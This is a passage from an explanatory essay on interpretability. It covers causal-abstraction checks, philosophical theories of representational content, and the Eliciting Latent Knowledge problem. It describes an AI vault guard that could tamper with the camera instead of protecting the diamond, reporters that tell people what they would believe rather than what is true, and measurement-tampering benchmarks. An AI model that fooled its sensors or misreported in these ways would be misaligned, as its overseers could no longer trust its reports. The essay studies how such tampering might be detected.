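Sutter and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the removal test on Llama. When researchers remove part of a language model, other parts sometimes compensate, so the model may have been using the removed part even if accuracy drops only slightly.

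*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) distinguishes two ways this can happen. In preemption, one component produces the effect and keeps another from contributing. If a researcher removes the first, the second takes over. Language models have such backups among their attention heads, the components that move information between words. A search that removes one component at a time can miss the backup, because removing it while the main component is working changes nothing. After finding the main component, a researcher can remove it and search again.

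In simultaneous overdetermination, two components act together and either alone would be enough to produce the effect, like the two units that could each lift the barrier. Suppose one component responds to geographical terms and another to political terms, and both make a model more likely to name a country. On questions that contain both kinds of term, each component can look unnecessary because the other is also active. Questions that contain only one kind would show the effect of each component separately.

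Testing every combination of components would find such cases but quickly becomes impractical, since 1,000 components already form 499,500 pairs. Mueller recommends using varied inputs and activating components as well as removing them.

It isn't clear how often simultaneous overdetermination occurs. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated it in a large language model, although redundancy is common. Usually each component adds something to the output, so removing it has at least a small effect. But researchers often keep only components whose effect exceeds some threshold, so they may discard several partly redundant causes that matter together.

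### Dependencies that do not chain

Confirming each arrow in a causal model doesn't show that the whole chain works. Mueller illustrates this with a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. The boulder causes him to duck, and ducking causes him to survive. But the boulder doesn't cause his survival, since he would also have survived if it had never moved.

In a network, one neuron can strongly affect a second, and the second can strongly affect the output, while the first has almost no overall effect on the output. This may happen because the first neuron also triggers something that cancels the second's contribution. We can safely infer an overall effect from the two separate effects if every path from the first variable to the output goes through the second, and if the first can set the second to any of its values. An entire layer may be a bottleneck of this kind,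 but a single neuron rarely is.

The opposite mistake is to discard every component that has no measurable effect on the final output. Earlier researchers tracing how a small Pythia model continues numbered lists found a component in a later layer that promotes the next number, but no earlier components leading to it. Mueller repeated the search with that component's activation as the target instead of the model's output, and found earlier components that the first search had left out. These responded to particular numbers, then to sequences of numbers, and then to increasing sequences, and they helped explain how the model recognised a numbered list.

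When an observer's model has several steps, it is best to test each arrow by measuring the variable it points to, and then to test the whole chain's effect on the output.

### A checklist

An observer who finds a high IIA can run the following checks in order. The early checks mostly reuse the original search, and the later ones need more new experiments.

| Check | What it can exclude | What may still be wrong |
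|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the IIA with the network's ordinary accuracy, and swap some inputs with themselves | A map that solves a task the network can't do | A false match in a network that does the task well |
| 2. Try neurons first, then rotations, then more flexible maps | A non-linear lookup table, if a rotation is enough | A dormant pathway or parasite feature |
| 3. Repeat the search on randomised copies of the network | A score that the map could reach in almost any network | A false link between directions that training created |
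| 4. Test words or objects that were absent from the search | A map that works only for the examples it was trained on | A parasite feature that also works for new words |
| 5. Search for a variable that makes no sense, such as a carry worth 3 | The assumption that only a real variable could score so well, if the nonsense variable also succeeds | A false match, even if the nonsense variable fails |
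| 6. Compare the states after swaps with ordinary states | A match that depends on a dormant pathway | A parasite feature that leads to states the network normally visits |
| 7. Draw the intervention landscape | A parasite feature whose separating and steering directions clearly differ | A false match whose two directions nearly coincide |
| 8. Remove the matched directions, and compare with random removals | The claim that the network needs them, if accuracy holds up and no backup takes over | An undiscovered backup |
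| 9. Activate components as well as removing them, and remove some in combination | The claim that a component is irrelevant, if either test reveals an effect | Redundancy among groups too large to search |
| 10. Test rival algorithms in the same way, and measure each arrow separately | The claim that only one algorithm fits, if a rival does as well | A rival that nobody has proposed |

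## Deciding what an internal variable is about

Suppose a state in an image network plays the role of the variable "horse present" and has passed all ten checks, but it also becomes active for some cows photographed at night. The same activations and swaps fit three descriptions of this state. It could be a horse detector that sometimes makes mistakes, an accurate detector of horse-shaped outlines, or an accurate detector of "horses or cows at night".

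Philosophers call an internal state a vehicle, and they call the thing it is about its content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use "feature" for both a direction in activation space and the thing in the picture, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Causal tests identify vehicles but provide less evidence about content. Geiger and colleagues suggest that a state in the middle of a network gets its content from its causal role, but they assume that the inputs and outputs already have content. A state with the right role can be about a horse if the input is about a horse, but if the input is only a grid of pixels, the same role makes the state about a pattern of pixels.

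### Harding's three conditions

In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding drew three conditions from the literature on representation. A state R represents a property P in a given task if:

- R carries information about P (information)
- the system uses that information to perform the task (use)
- R can represent P wrongly (misrepresentation).

Geiger and colleagues apply these conditions to B₂, the variable for whether the second pair matches in the same-or-different task. Let the second pair be two faces, and let P be the property of having the same expression. B₂ meets the information condition because in ordinary runs it is 1 exactly when the expressions match. It meets the use condition because the answer depends on comparing B₂ with B₁. We can show that it can misrepresent by presenting two smiling faces and setting B₂ to 0. The answer is then wrong whether or not the first pair matches.

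In that example the experimenter caused the mistake. For the network to make this kind of mistake by itself, an ordinary input has to produce the wrong state. Suppose a trained network treats a smile and a smirk as matching because the pair puts its B₂ units into the state they usually have for matching faces. We can naturally say that the state misrepresents the pair, and that this explains the wrong answer. An observer has to check the state to know this, because a wrong answer can also arise later in the network. This happens in the hand-built network when both pairs are mismatched, but one by much more than the other.

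The difficulty is that an observer can always revise the model. For example, they could define B₂\* as 1 if the expressions match or if the pair is this smile and this smirk. The revised model fits everything the network does, so strictly speaking it is the one the network implements. Under this model, the state was correct for the smirk. An observer who revises the model after every error will end up with a perfect fit and no errors.

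### Whether a simpler model explains better

Geiger and colleagues reply that the original model may still explain more, because it is simpler and because a general practice of ascribing simple algorithms may lead to better predictions. Suppose the network gets 990 of 1,000 face pairs right, and the ten errors have nothing in common. The original model predicts 990 of the network's answers, and a revised model that lists the ten exceptions predicts all 1,000. But the list doesn't improve predictions for new pairs, because the two models predict the same answer for each one.

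That is a reason to prefer the simple model, but it doesn't show that the ten answers are mistakes. Describing all 1,000 answers with the simple model requires the same list, labeled "mistakes". Picking out ten pairs from 1,000 takes about 78 bits with either label, so simplicity gives no reason to choose one label over the other.

Now suppose the errors follow a pattern in which the network treats any pair with one face in shadow as matching. A model with the rule "same expression, or one face in shadow" is only slightly longer and predicts new errors that the simple model misses, so it is the better explanation. Simplicity therefore gives us a reason to ignore scattered errors, but not to count regular ones as errors, and responses to cows at night may well be regular.

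New kinds of input are more informative. If a child who compares shapes and faces can also compare arrows pointing up or down, this supports the hypothesis that the child has a general idea of sameness. If the child fails, Geiger and colleagues conclude that the state represents sameness only within a limited domain. Researchers can test networks the same way, but a network might compare arrows perfectly and still treat every shaded pair as a match. Researchers would still need a reason to call that a mistake.

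### Why causes alone leave no room for error

The simplest theory of content, that a state represents whatever causes it, cannot account for error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who mistakes a small fox for a cat. If her belief is about whatever causes beliefs of that type, its content is "a cat or a small fox", and she is right. Anything that causes such a mistake becomes part of the content. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because the theory produces contents joined by "or" when the content should be just "a cat".

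Replacing causes with statistical information does not settle what an internal variable is about. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) imagine someone wearing glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. The wearer reaches left for things on the right, although their visual states carry as much information about location as anyone else's. Even when vision works normally, information does not determine what a visual state is about. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and surface texture.

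Fred Dretske used a stricter relation, which he called indication. A state indicates a condition only if, in normal circumstances, the condition is certain to hold whenever the state occurs. His example, from an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, is a doorbell. As long as only people ring doorbells, a ring indicates that a person is at the door. If squirrels start ringing doorbells because people make them out of nuts, a ring no longer indicates a person. But a state cannot indicate something false, so indication by itself cannot explain misrepresentation either.

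Some philosophers say that a state is about whatever causes it in good conditions. On this view, if only horses activate a state in daylight, the state is about horses, and its activation by a cow at night is an error. It is hard to specify the good conditions without defining them as the ones in which the state is right. If a network's training images include both day and night scenes, nothing in its activations marks daylight as the standard.

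Baker and colleagues describe how researchers often supply their own standard for what counts as a mistake by assuming a task. Suppose electrical outlets activate a brain area for faces exactly as faces do. If we consider only the information it carries, the area represents "a face or an outlet". But if its task is to identify other people, its response to outlets is a mistake. Researchers can also get a standard from assumptions about how later parts of the system read the state. If those parts can separate faces from outlets only with a straight boundary, they will treat some outlets as faces. However, what counts as the task depends on how researchers describe it. Wall texture is irrelevant if a rat's task is to find its way through a maze, but it matters if the task is to find food and the rat could climb out.

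### Content from a history of selection

Teleosemantics is an attempt to derive the standard of correctness from the system's past. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but natural selection preserved them because they pumped, so pumping is their function. A heart that stops still has that function and is failing to perform it. In the same way, if selection favoured a brain state because it registered horses, its function is to register horses, and it misrepresents when a cow activates it. A map and a coastline each carry information about the other, but on this view the map is about the coastline, and not the other way round, because the mapmaker adjusted the map to fit the coastline.

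A state with such a function can even be wrong most of the time. If missing a predator is ten times as harmful to an animal as fleeing unnecessarily, the animal should flee whenever the chance of a predator is above 1 in 11. Most of its alarms may be false, but they are still about predators, because selection favoured them for the few that were true. If a state were instead about whatever usually causes it, the alarms would be about rustling leaves.

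What a signal is about can depend more on the creature that uses it than on the one that produces it. In *Teleosemantics*, David Papineau discusses monkeys that run up trees when they hear the call for a leopard, look up at the call for an eagle and look down at the call for a snake. On his analysis, each call is true in the circumstances where the listeners' response would help them survive.

### Near causes and far ones

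Even when an internal state has a history of selection, it can be unclear which cause in the chain leading to it the state is about. When you see a chair across the room, the chair is the distal (far) cause of your visual state, and the light entering your eyes is a proximal (near) cause. You see the chair as an object you could walk to and sit on, so a theory of content should imply that your state is about the chair. When an image network processes a photo of a horse, the horse is the distal cause and the pixels are a proximal cause.

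Dretske illustrated the problem with ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull them along the earth's magnetic field, down into mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held above them can lead them up to their death. If the magnets' function is to indicate low-oxygen mud, the bacteria misrepresent where it is, but if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they make no mistake. Selection favoured both, because the bacteria found the mud by following the field.

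In 1986 Dretske answered that only creatures able to learn new ways of detecting the same distal thing can represent it determinately. Because such a creature could keep learning, no fixed list of proximal signals would cover everything the state responds to. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, when the list is complete. For a network whose weights no longer change, the list is complete when training ends. Dretske's idea still suggests an experiment, in which researchers could give the car-park network a pressure plate in the road as a second source of information, continue its training, and see whether the plate comes to activate the state that the camera already activates. If it did, the state would be less likely to be about camera images alone.

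Karen Neander proposed a different solution, based on means and ends. A visual system responds to light reflected from an object as a means of responding to the object, not the other way round. If selection favoured both responses, and favoured the response to light because it was a means to the other, the content is the object.

Neander and Ruth Millikan disagree about which distal property an internal state is about. A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving. Millikan thinks the frog's state is about food, because food made the response useful to the systems that rely on it, such as the frog's digestion. Neander thinks the state is about something small, dark and moving, because those are the features the visual system was able to respond to. Selection could not have favoured sensitivity to nutrition, because the visual system never had it.

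Paul Pietroski invented creatures called kimu to show what is odd about Millikan's answer. A mutation lets some kimu see red. They enjoy the sight so much that they climb a hill every morning to watch the sunrise, and so avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Selection favours the mutation only because it keeps kimu away from snorf. On Millikan's theory, the state that red produces is about the absence of snorf. But a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and if someone plants a red flag among a crowd of snorf, it will eagerly join them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan accepts this consequence and argues that the properties a state represents need not be the ones that cause it.

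The CoinRun agent that learned to run right is in much the same position as the kimu.

| State | Content if it depends on what the state responds to (Neander) | Content if it depends on what made the response useful (Millikan) |
|---|---|---|
| The frog's prey state | Something small, dark and moving | Food |
| The kimu's red state | Red | No snorf here |
| The state that steers the CoinRun agent | The way right | The way to the coin |

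On Millikan's account, the agent's state misrepresented where the coin was when the agent ran past it. On Neander's, the state correctly represented which direction was rightward, and the agent may have had no state about coins. The content Neander's account assigns to the state is better for predicting what the agent will do next, while the content Millikan's assigns identifies what training rewarded. An observer should report both, because the difference between them is what went wrong in training.

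Fodor objected that selection can't distinguish between things that always occur together. If all the small, dark, moving things in a pond are flies, a frog does exactly as well by snapping at small, dark, moving things as by snapping at flies. The usual answer is that selection depends on causes. The heart's thumping always accompanied its pumping, but only the pumping kept animals alive. This answer doesn't decide between Neander and Millikan, because detecting small, dark things and getting fed both helped frogs to survive.

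Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin object more generally that a history of selection explains only a relation between a creature and its surroundings that falls short of real content. Mann and Pain (2022) reply in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content* that this objection relies on two requirements: content must be capable of being true or false, and it must distinguish between different ways of describing the same thing. The objection succeeds only if teleosemantics has to meet both.

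### Relations a system exploits, and predictions

Nicholas Shea's theory, as Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) present it in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, relies less on evolution because learning alone can give a state its function. On this theory, a state represents something by standing in a relation to it that the system exploits. The relation may be a correlation or a correspondence in structure, like that between distances on a map and on the ground. The theory has to require that the system exploits the relation, because some correspondence exists between almost any two sets of things.

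Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave the language model GPT-3 a few colour names with their numerical red-green-blue (RGB) codes, and it then produced good codes for other colour names. The model's internal arrangement of colour words may therefore correspond to the arrangement of colours. But it may also correspond to how people use the words, since "red" probably appears near "orange" more often than near "green". The correspondence with usage is enough to explain the model's success if its task is to predict text, but the correspondence with colours explains more if its task is to give correct colour codes. So Shea's account also depends on how we describe the task.

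Coelho Mollo and Millière consider it misguided to worry about whether content is fully determinate, since they treat theories of content as tools for scientific explanation. That is reasonable when the things a state might be about always occur together. But an observer who asks whether a state is about horses or outlines wants to know what will happen when one appears without the other.

Another view is that only the predictions that follow from a state can be right or wrong, not the state itself. Some readers defended this view in an online discussion between an alignment researcher and a philosopher about misrepresentation. Suppose a cow at night activates your horse state. If you then expect brown fur or black-and-white spots with equal probability, "a horse or a cow at night" may be an accurate description of what the state means. But if you confidently expect a horse, and a torch then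 reveals a cow, your prediction was wrong.

This suggests a test for networks that do more than label pictures. A denoising network, for example, reconstructs a clear picture from a noisy one. If it adds a mane to a dark, noisy picture of a cow, it has represented the cow as a horse, and researchers can compare its output with the original. A classifier that outputs only the word "horse" makes no further predictions to check.

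The objection to this view is that predictions have content too. We still need to explain what makes a state an expectation of brown fur, and we have the same competing theories to choose from. For the denoising network, this is easy only because the prediction is about pixels, so its content is proximal again. The same problem arises for text, as in the example of Santa Claus. One reader pointed out that someone who thinks Santa is green and hates fun will make bad predictions about what other people say about him. But a child who believes in Santa and an adult who knows the stories may predict this equally well. We therefore cannot tell from success at predicting text whether a state is about Santa or about what people say about him.

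### Whether training supplies the history

The alignment researcher and the philosopher concluded that, on the teleosemantic view, interpretability researchers would have to study both what a state does now and what training optimised it to do. The researcher was unsure this was the right approach, but thought it at least addresses misrepresentation, which correlations do not.

This advice is practical for a classifier trained on labelled pictures, because researchers can inspect the training data. If the data included pictures of cows at night labelled "cow", training penalised the network for treating them as horses, so its response to a cow at night is an error relative to that training. If those pictures were labelled "horse", training encouraged the response. If the data included no cows at night, the training history does not distinguish between "horse" and "a horse or a cow at night".

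One reader suggested judging such cases by what happens later. If a friend points out the cow's horns and the state then stops responding to cows at night, the earlier response was an error. Geiger and colleagues mention Cameron Buckner's related idea that a tendency towards correction can make the simpler model an ideal that the network approaches. But if the standard depends entirely on later events, what a state is about today depends on whether someone corrects the network tomorrow or switches it off.

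Another reader doubted that training puts pressure on any particular part of a network. A network could recognise objects perfectly with parts that respond to "a horse or a night cow or a submarine or the back leg of a tarantula", if it had enough of them, suitably arranged. Gradient descent does put pressure on each part, because it adjusts every weight according to its effect on the total error. But one part's false alarms don't add to that error if other parts cancel them. Training therefore gives a function to the whole network more clearly than to any one state inside it.

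Researchers can repeat training with changes, which they can't do with evolution, so they can investigate Fodor's question by experiment. To find out whether the coin or the wall beside it was responsible for what the CoinRun agent learned, they can remove one and train new agents. They would need many runs because results vary with the random seed.

Researchers could study misrepresentation by building networks with deliberately unreliable detectors. One reader proposed training small networks on noisy signals, with rewards that penalize missed detections more than false alarms, or the reverse. Researchers would then know in advance what a state was meant to represent, and could check whether their methods recover "predator" from a state that responds mostly to noise.

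### What a language model's states are about

Language models pose a harder problem because they can be trained on text alone. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask how the internal states of these models could be about the world. They call this the vector grounding problem because the models compute with vectors, which are lists of numbers. The name adapts Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem. Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese using only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where symbols are defined only by other symbols.

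Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some language models can have internal states that are about the world. They first look for a causal connection between the model and the world. The connection is indirect, since the world affected what people wrote and the model was trained on that text. Many human connections to the world are indirect too. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but their thoughts about it are still about uranium.

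A causal connection doesn't explain how a state could be wrong, so Coelho Mollo and Millière also look for a function that involves the world. In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. If it completes a flat-earth pamphlet with "the earth is flat", it has done this well. Many models then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank several answers to the same prompt by criteria that typically include truthfulness, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that this gives the language model the function of producing true statements, so it misrepresents when it produces false ones.

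They think some models can acquire such a function from examples in a prompt, even without human feedback. When GPT-3 learned to match colour names with codes, facts about colours determined whether it succeeded. The function lasts only as long as the prompt, and acquiring it doesn't change the model's weights, but they argue that this still counts as learning.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) reaches a different conclusion from the same theory of content. It argues that the internal features of a model trained only to predict text represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning then redirects them towards human beliefs, as expressed in text and in people's judgments of the model's answers. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) objects that a language model gets its connection to the world second-hand, from human raters. He argues that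 teleosemantics became credible as a theory of organisms that had to feed and flee, and that it explains much less about a system whose training selects for adequate language. In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant argues that a language model as a whole represents a class of appropriate texts defined by the model's makers, in the way that a scientific model represents its target.

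Neander's distinction between means and ends favours the critics. A frog's response to light is a means of getting food, which keeps it alive. When a model is trained on human feedback, the score changes its weights. The score depends on rankings, which depend on the raters' beliefs, which depend partly on the facts. Training favours true answers because they are a means to high scores, so if the raters share a false belief, training favours the false answer.

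However, developers also select which models and training methods to keep. If they check answers against the facts and discard methods that produce falsehoods, this selection favours truth more directly. The more they check for themselves, the more strongly it favours truth over belief. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that design choices can give AI systems functions, at least to the extent that they give functions to other artefacts.

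An observer can investigate whether a state is about the truth or about raters' beliefs by testing the model on questions that raters commonly get wrong. If a state matched to "this statement is true" follows the common belief on those questions, calling it a truth variable will lead to wrong predictions. If it follows the facts, that is evidence against the hypothesis that it is only about raters' beliefs, although the model may have learned the facts from text by better-informed writers. A state about human beliefs can still be useful. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that a system can have competence relevant to the world, at least in the case of understanding, without having states directed at the world.

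## Separating an object from the sensor that reports it

A network that learns about an object through a sensor can end up responding to the sensor's output instead of the object. Suppose a network is trained on camera footage to detect whether a diamond is in a vault. The diamond is the distal cause of the network's state, and the picture is a proximal one. The two almost always agree, so it rarely matters which one the network responds to, but it does matter if a thief takes the diamond and hangs a photograph of it in front of the lens.

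To track the diamond, the network needs information besides the picture. If the picture were its only input, a perfect photograph of the diamond would produce the same internal states as the real diamond, and so the same answer. Suppose the network also receives a log of everything the vault's doors and motors did. A theft leaves traces in the log, although a person might not be able to interpret them.

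### Ten scenes in ten thousand

Imagine 10,000 recorded scenes, in which the diamond and the picture agree in all but ten:

| Scene | Number | Answer if the network follows the diamond | Answer if it follows the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in the vault and in the picture | 5,000 | yes | yes |
| No diamond in the vault or in the picture | 4,990 | no | no |
| No diamond, but a photograph of it in front of the lens | 10 | no | yes |

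A network that follows the picture is right about the diamond in 9,990 scenes, or 99.9 percent. It disagrees with a network that follows the diamond only in the ten photograph scenes. The wrong network can even have the higher overall accuracy. A network that follows the diamond but makes random mistakes in 1 percent of scenes scores only 99 percent, although it would probably detect nine or ten of the disguised thefts, while the network that follows the picture would detect none.

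Random testing is likely to miss the difference. A sample of 100 scenes has a 90 percent chance of containing no photograph scene, and even a sample of 1,000 has a 35 percent chance.

### What swaps can reveal

Suppose an engineer finds a state that fully controls the network's answer. If the state is about the diamond, copying it from a source scene into a base scene should produce "yes" whenever the source scene contains a diamond. If it is about the picture, the answer should be "yes" whenever the source picture shows a diamond. The base scene doesn't affect the answer, because the swap overwrites its state.

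The two hypotheses therefore make different predictions only when the source is a photograph scene. The 10,000 scenes form 100 million ordered pairs, and 100,000 of those have a photograph scene as the source. If the state follows the picture, the diamond hypothesis still gets an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 99.9 percent, or 100 percent if the engineer uses only scenes where the diamond and the picture agree. Choosing impactful pairs doesn't help, because a swap between a real diamond and an empty vault changes both variables.

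Searching for a direction in activation space has the same problem. Suppose the network stores the diamond in a coordinate d and the picture in a coordinate p. Each is 1 for present and −1 for absent, and the network answers "no" only when p is negative, so it ignores d. The engineer looks for a "diamond" direction at an angle θ from the d axis. A swap along that direction gives

p_new = p_base + sin θ × [cos θ × (d_source − d_base) + sin θ × (p_source − p_base)]

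In the agreeing scenes, d and p always change together, so every direction between 22.5 and 112.5 degrees gives the predicted answer on every swap. This range includes the picture coordinate, at 90 degrees, and the direction halfway between the two coordinates. The diamond coordinate, at 0 degrees, would fail because swapping it has no effect. But the engineer cannot recognise that coordinate, since d and p had the same value in every scene.

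One photograph scene is enough to refute the diamond hypothesis here. Let the base be a real diamond (d = 1) and the source be the photograph (d = −1). Since p is 1 in both, p_new = 1 − sin 2θ. This is never negative, so the network answers "yes" whichever direction the engineer chose, whereas the diamond hypothesis predicts "no".

### Two reporters

The vault example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report by the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC). In it, an AI system protects the diamond by operating machinery too complicated for its owners to follow. The system includes a predictor, which uses early footage and a proposed series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system chooses actions whose predicted footage looks good to people, so tampering with the camera could do as well as protecting the diamond.

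The predictor must account for the tampering to predict the footage correctly afterward. Christiano and colleagues ask how to train a reporter, an additional part of the network that uses the predictor's internal states to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes the predictor's knowledge and a person's understanding as two Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables and arrows in which the probability of each variable depends on the variables that point to it. Once some variables are observed, one can calculate probabilities for the rest. The person's network might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor's might instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there.

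One possible reporter, the direct translator, calculates the person's variables from the predictor's, searching the points in space for the diamond and reporting where it is. Another, the human simulator, takes only the actions and footage from the predictor and infers what a person would conclude from them. If a thief has taken the diamond and hung up a convincing photograph of it, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe.

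People can label only scenes they understand, and both reporters give the same answers in those scenes. Their training error is therefore equal, and the data don't favour either one. Mistaken labels are worse because they favour the simulator. If people label the ten photograph scenes "yes", the simulator matches all 10,000 labels and the translator matches only 9,990. Adding scenes that separate the object from the sensor therefore helps only if the labels are right.

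Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if it is the most probable one according to the agent's own causal model. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs as well as possible under all conditions simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training can still produce an agent that simulates the evaluator. The second result doesn't establish how likely this outcome is, and it applies only to training methods that don't favor one equally capable agent over another. A method that also examines an agent's internal states could avoid this outcome.

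### Attempts to rule out the simulator

Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to favour the translator and looked for a case in which each would fail. One is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then label the scenes. This person knows which trick they used, so they can correctly label scenes that would fool an observer. But the reporter could learn to simulate a more careful observer who checks for every trick a person might think of. That reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.

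Training could also penalise a reporter for relying on variables that the predictor computes late. The diamond's location affects what the camera shows, so the predictor presumably computes the location first. A counterexample is a thief who first rigs the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the thief will take it is still uncertain. A reporter can then predict people's beliefs before the predictor has computed whether the diamond will be stolen.

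Rewarding reporters whose answers depend more on the predictor's state doesn't solve the problem either. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a contest for solutions, explains that a simulator could use the state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the footage. Its answers would then change with the state without being about what the state represents.

One contest entry proposed an intervention in which a person asks the reporter to alter the predictor's state so that the diamond is gone but the predicted footage stays the same. The person then resets the reporter and questions it about the altered state. The person knows the right answer because they specified the change, so this creates a separating case without staging a theft. But the reporter might hide a signal in the altered state that marks it as a test. The change might also be hard to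 make without disturbing much else in the predictor.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the vault into short computer programs. Each program starts with a diamond in a list, then runs commands by a "protector" and a "robber". Three measurements check the list for something shiny, something hard, and the word "Diamond". In one program, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, and the protector has overwritten the code that checks for shininess and the word "Diamond". All three measurements then wrongly indicate a diamond.

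Researchers trained a small language model to predict the measurements, using 5,000 programs in which the measurements were always right and 20,000 in which they could be wrong. In 10 percent of the second group, all three measurements indicated a diamond that wasn't there. They then tried to separate real diamonds from faked ones without using the true labels for the second group. Four methods beat the simple baselines, but none matched a probe trained on the true labels. One of the four learned signs of tampering from programs whose measurements contradicted each other, so it relied on some tampering attempts partly failing.

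A second dataset contained stories about AI systems that were told to earn a profit. On these stories, probes trained only on trustworthy examples ranked faked successes above real ones more than half the time. Checking a variable on easy scenes therefore doesn't guarantee that it will keep the same meaning on hard ones.

It might even be impossible to tell the two cases apart efficiently. Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* compares the problem to testing whether a number n is prime. The Fermat test checks whether aⁿ leaves the remainder a when divided by n, for a chosen number a smaller than n. Every prime passes, but so do a few composite numbers, such as 561 (3 × 11 × 17). Someone who knows only this test and searches for a prime with some rare property could find one of these composite numbers instead.

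Better tests for primes exist, but nobody knew them for many years. If a predictor forecast good footage from both real safety and tampering, and no efficient method could distinguish the two, interpretability could not help either. The essay's author knew of no pair of mechanisms that is clearly impossible to distinguish. He estimated about a 20 percent chance that distinct mechanisms are always distinguishable in a sense strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

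### When the object is only in the person's model

Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the agent share the same variables. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, is about what happens when they don't. People's values mostly concern latent variables, things they infer but do not observe directly, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. People also care about the true values of these variables, not only their own estimates, so they want others to be happy and not just look happy.

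The pointers problem is to find which variables in the world, or in another system's model, correspond to the variables in a person's model, and to define what "correspond" means. Some variables in a person's model correspond to nothing. For example, a person may value the happiness of ghosts, but if there are no ghosts, no measurement can show whether they are happy. An AI system that adopts this person's model will make bad predictions, but a better model may not define the thing the person values.

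Asking people to judge outcomes does not separate an object from reports of it. Suppose a system shows people pictures of possible worlds, and they give low rankings to those where mass graves appear in the news. The system may learn that they prefer killings to go unreported. People's choices are also incomplete evidence of what they value, because a person can care about the happiness of strangers whom their choices will never affect.

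A variable such as Diamond needs a definite value in every scene used to test a network. Suppose a thief replaces the diamond with another of the same size and quality. The owner may want that particular stone back, while a jeweller may consider the vault's contents unchanged. The tester has to decide whether Diamond refers to the original stone or to any equivalent one before a swap can show whether the network tracks it.

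One way to connect two models is to translate the states of one into states of the other. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) considers an agent that replaces its old model of the world with a new one. If U gives the value of each state in the old model, and φ maps new states to old ones, the agent can value a new state s at U(φ(s)). The paper proposes choosing φ so that the two models make similar predictions about what the agent will sense. This test can rule out many bad translations, but it can't choose between "diamond" and "picture of a diamond" if the two would produce the same sensations whatever the agent did.

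### Whether different learners find the same concepts

A more hopeful reply is that people and AI systems will usually learn the same concepts. According to Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, most human concepts summarise the information about one part of the world that is relevant to distant parts, and many kinds of mind arrive at roughly the same summaries. Even an alien could notice that trees form a repeating pattern, and that studying one tree helps predict others.

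Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give exact conditions for a version of this. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Each person's latent variable has to account for everything the observations have in common, so that they are independent once its value is known. This is called mediation. Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent if it also satisfies redundancy, which means that either observation alone is enough to determine it:

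Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

For example, two distant parts of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature. Measuring either part reveals that temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed state of one part gives no further information about the other.

If Alice's variable is natural, Bob's variable determines it, because Bob's variable must contain any information that the two observations share, and Alice's variable consists of such information. The converse also holds. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, so Alice can be sure of a translation in both cases only if each observation determines her variable.

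This proof also shows why the theorem doesn't solve the vault problem. Let X₁ be the camera picture and X₂ the reading of an always-accurate scale under the diamond. Exact redundancy requires the picture always to reveal whether the diamond is there, and it doesn't in the ten photograph scenes. The theorem's approximate version allows a little uncertainty. In the 10,000 scenes, the picture leaves only about 0.01 bits of uncertainty about the diamond, out of roughly 1 bit, so the diamond is very nearly a natural latent. But Bob can use the picture as his latent variable and the approximate guarantee still holds, because all ten scenes that matter fall within the permitted error.

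Natural latents also don't always exist. *A Test Suite for Concepts* finds that too few worked examples connect the mathematics to actual concepts. *The Plan*, a research update, calls natural latents a major foothold but reports that the main focus of the research shifted elsewhere in 2025.

Experiments suggest that trained networks converge. Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024, which holds that networks represent data in increasingly similar ways as they improve, even when some learn from images and others from text. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but notes that researchers don't agree on what the networks converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similar internal structures don't determine what a representation is about, and that someone relying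 on the hypothesis could mistake a spurious correlation for genuine representation.

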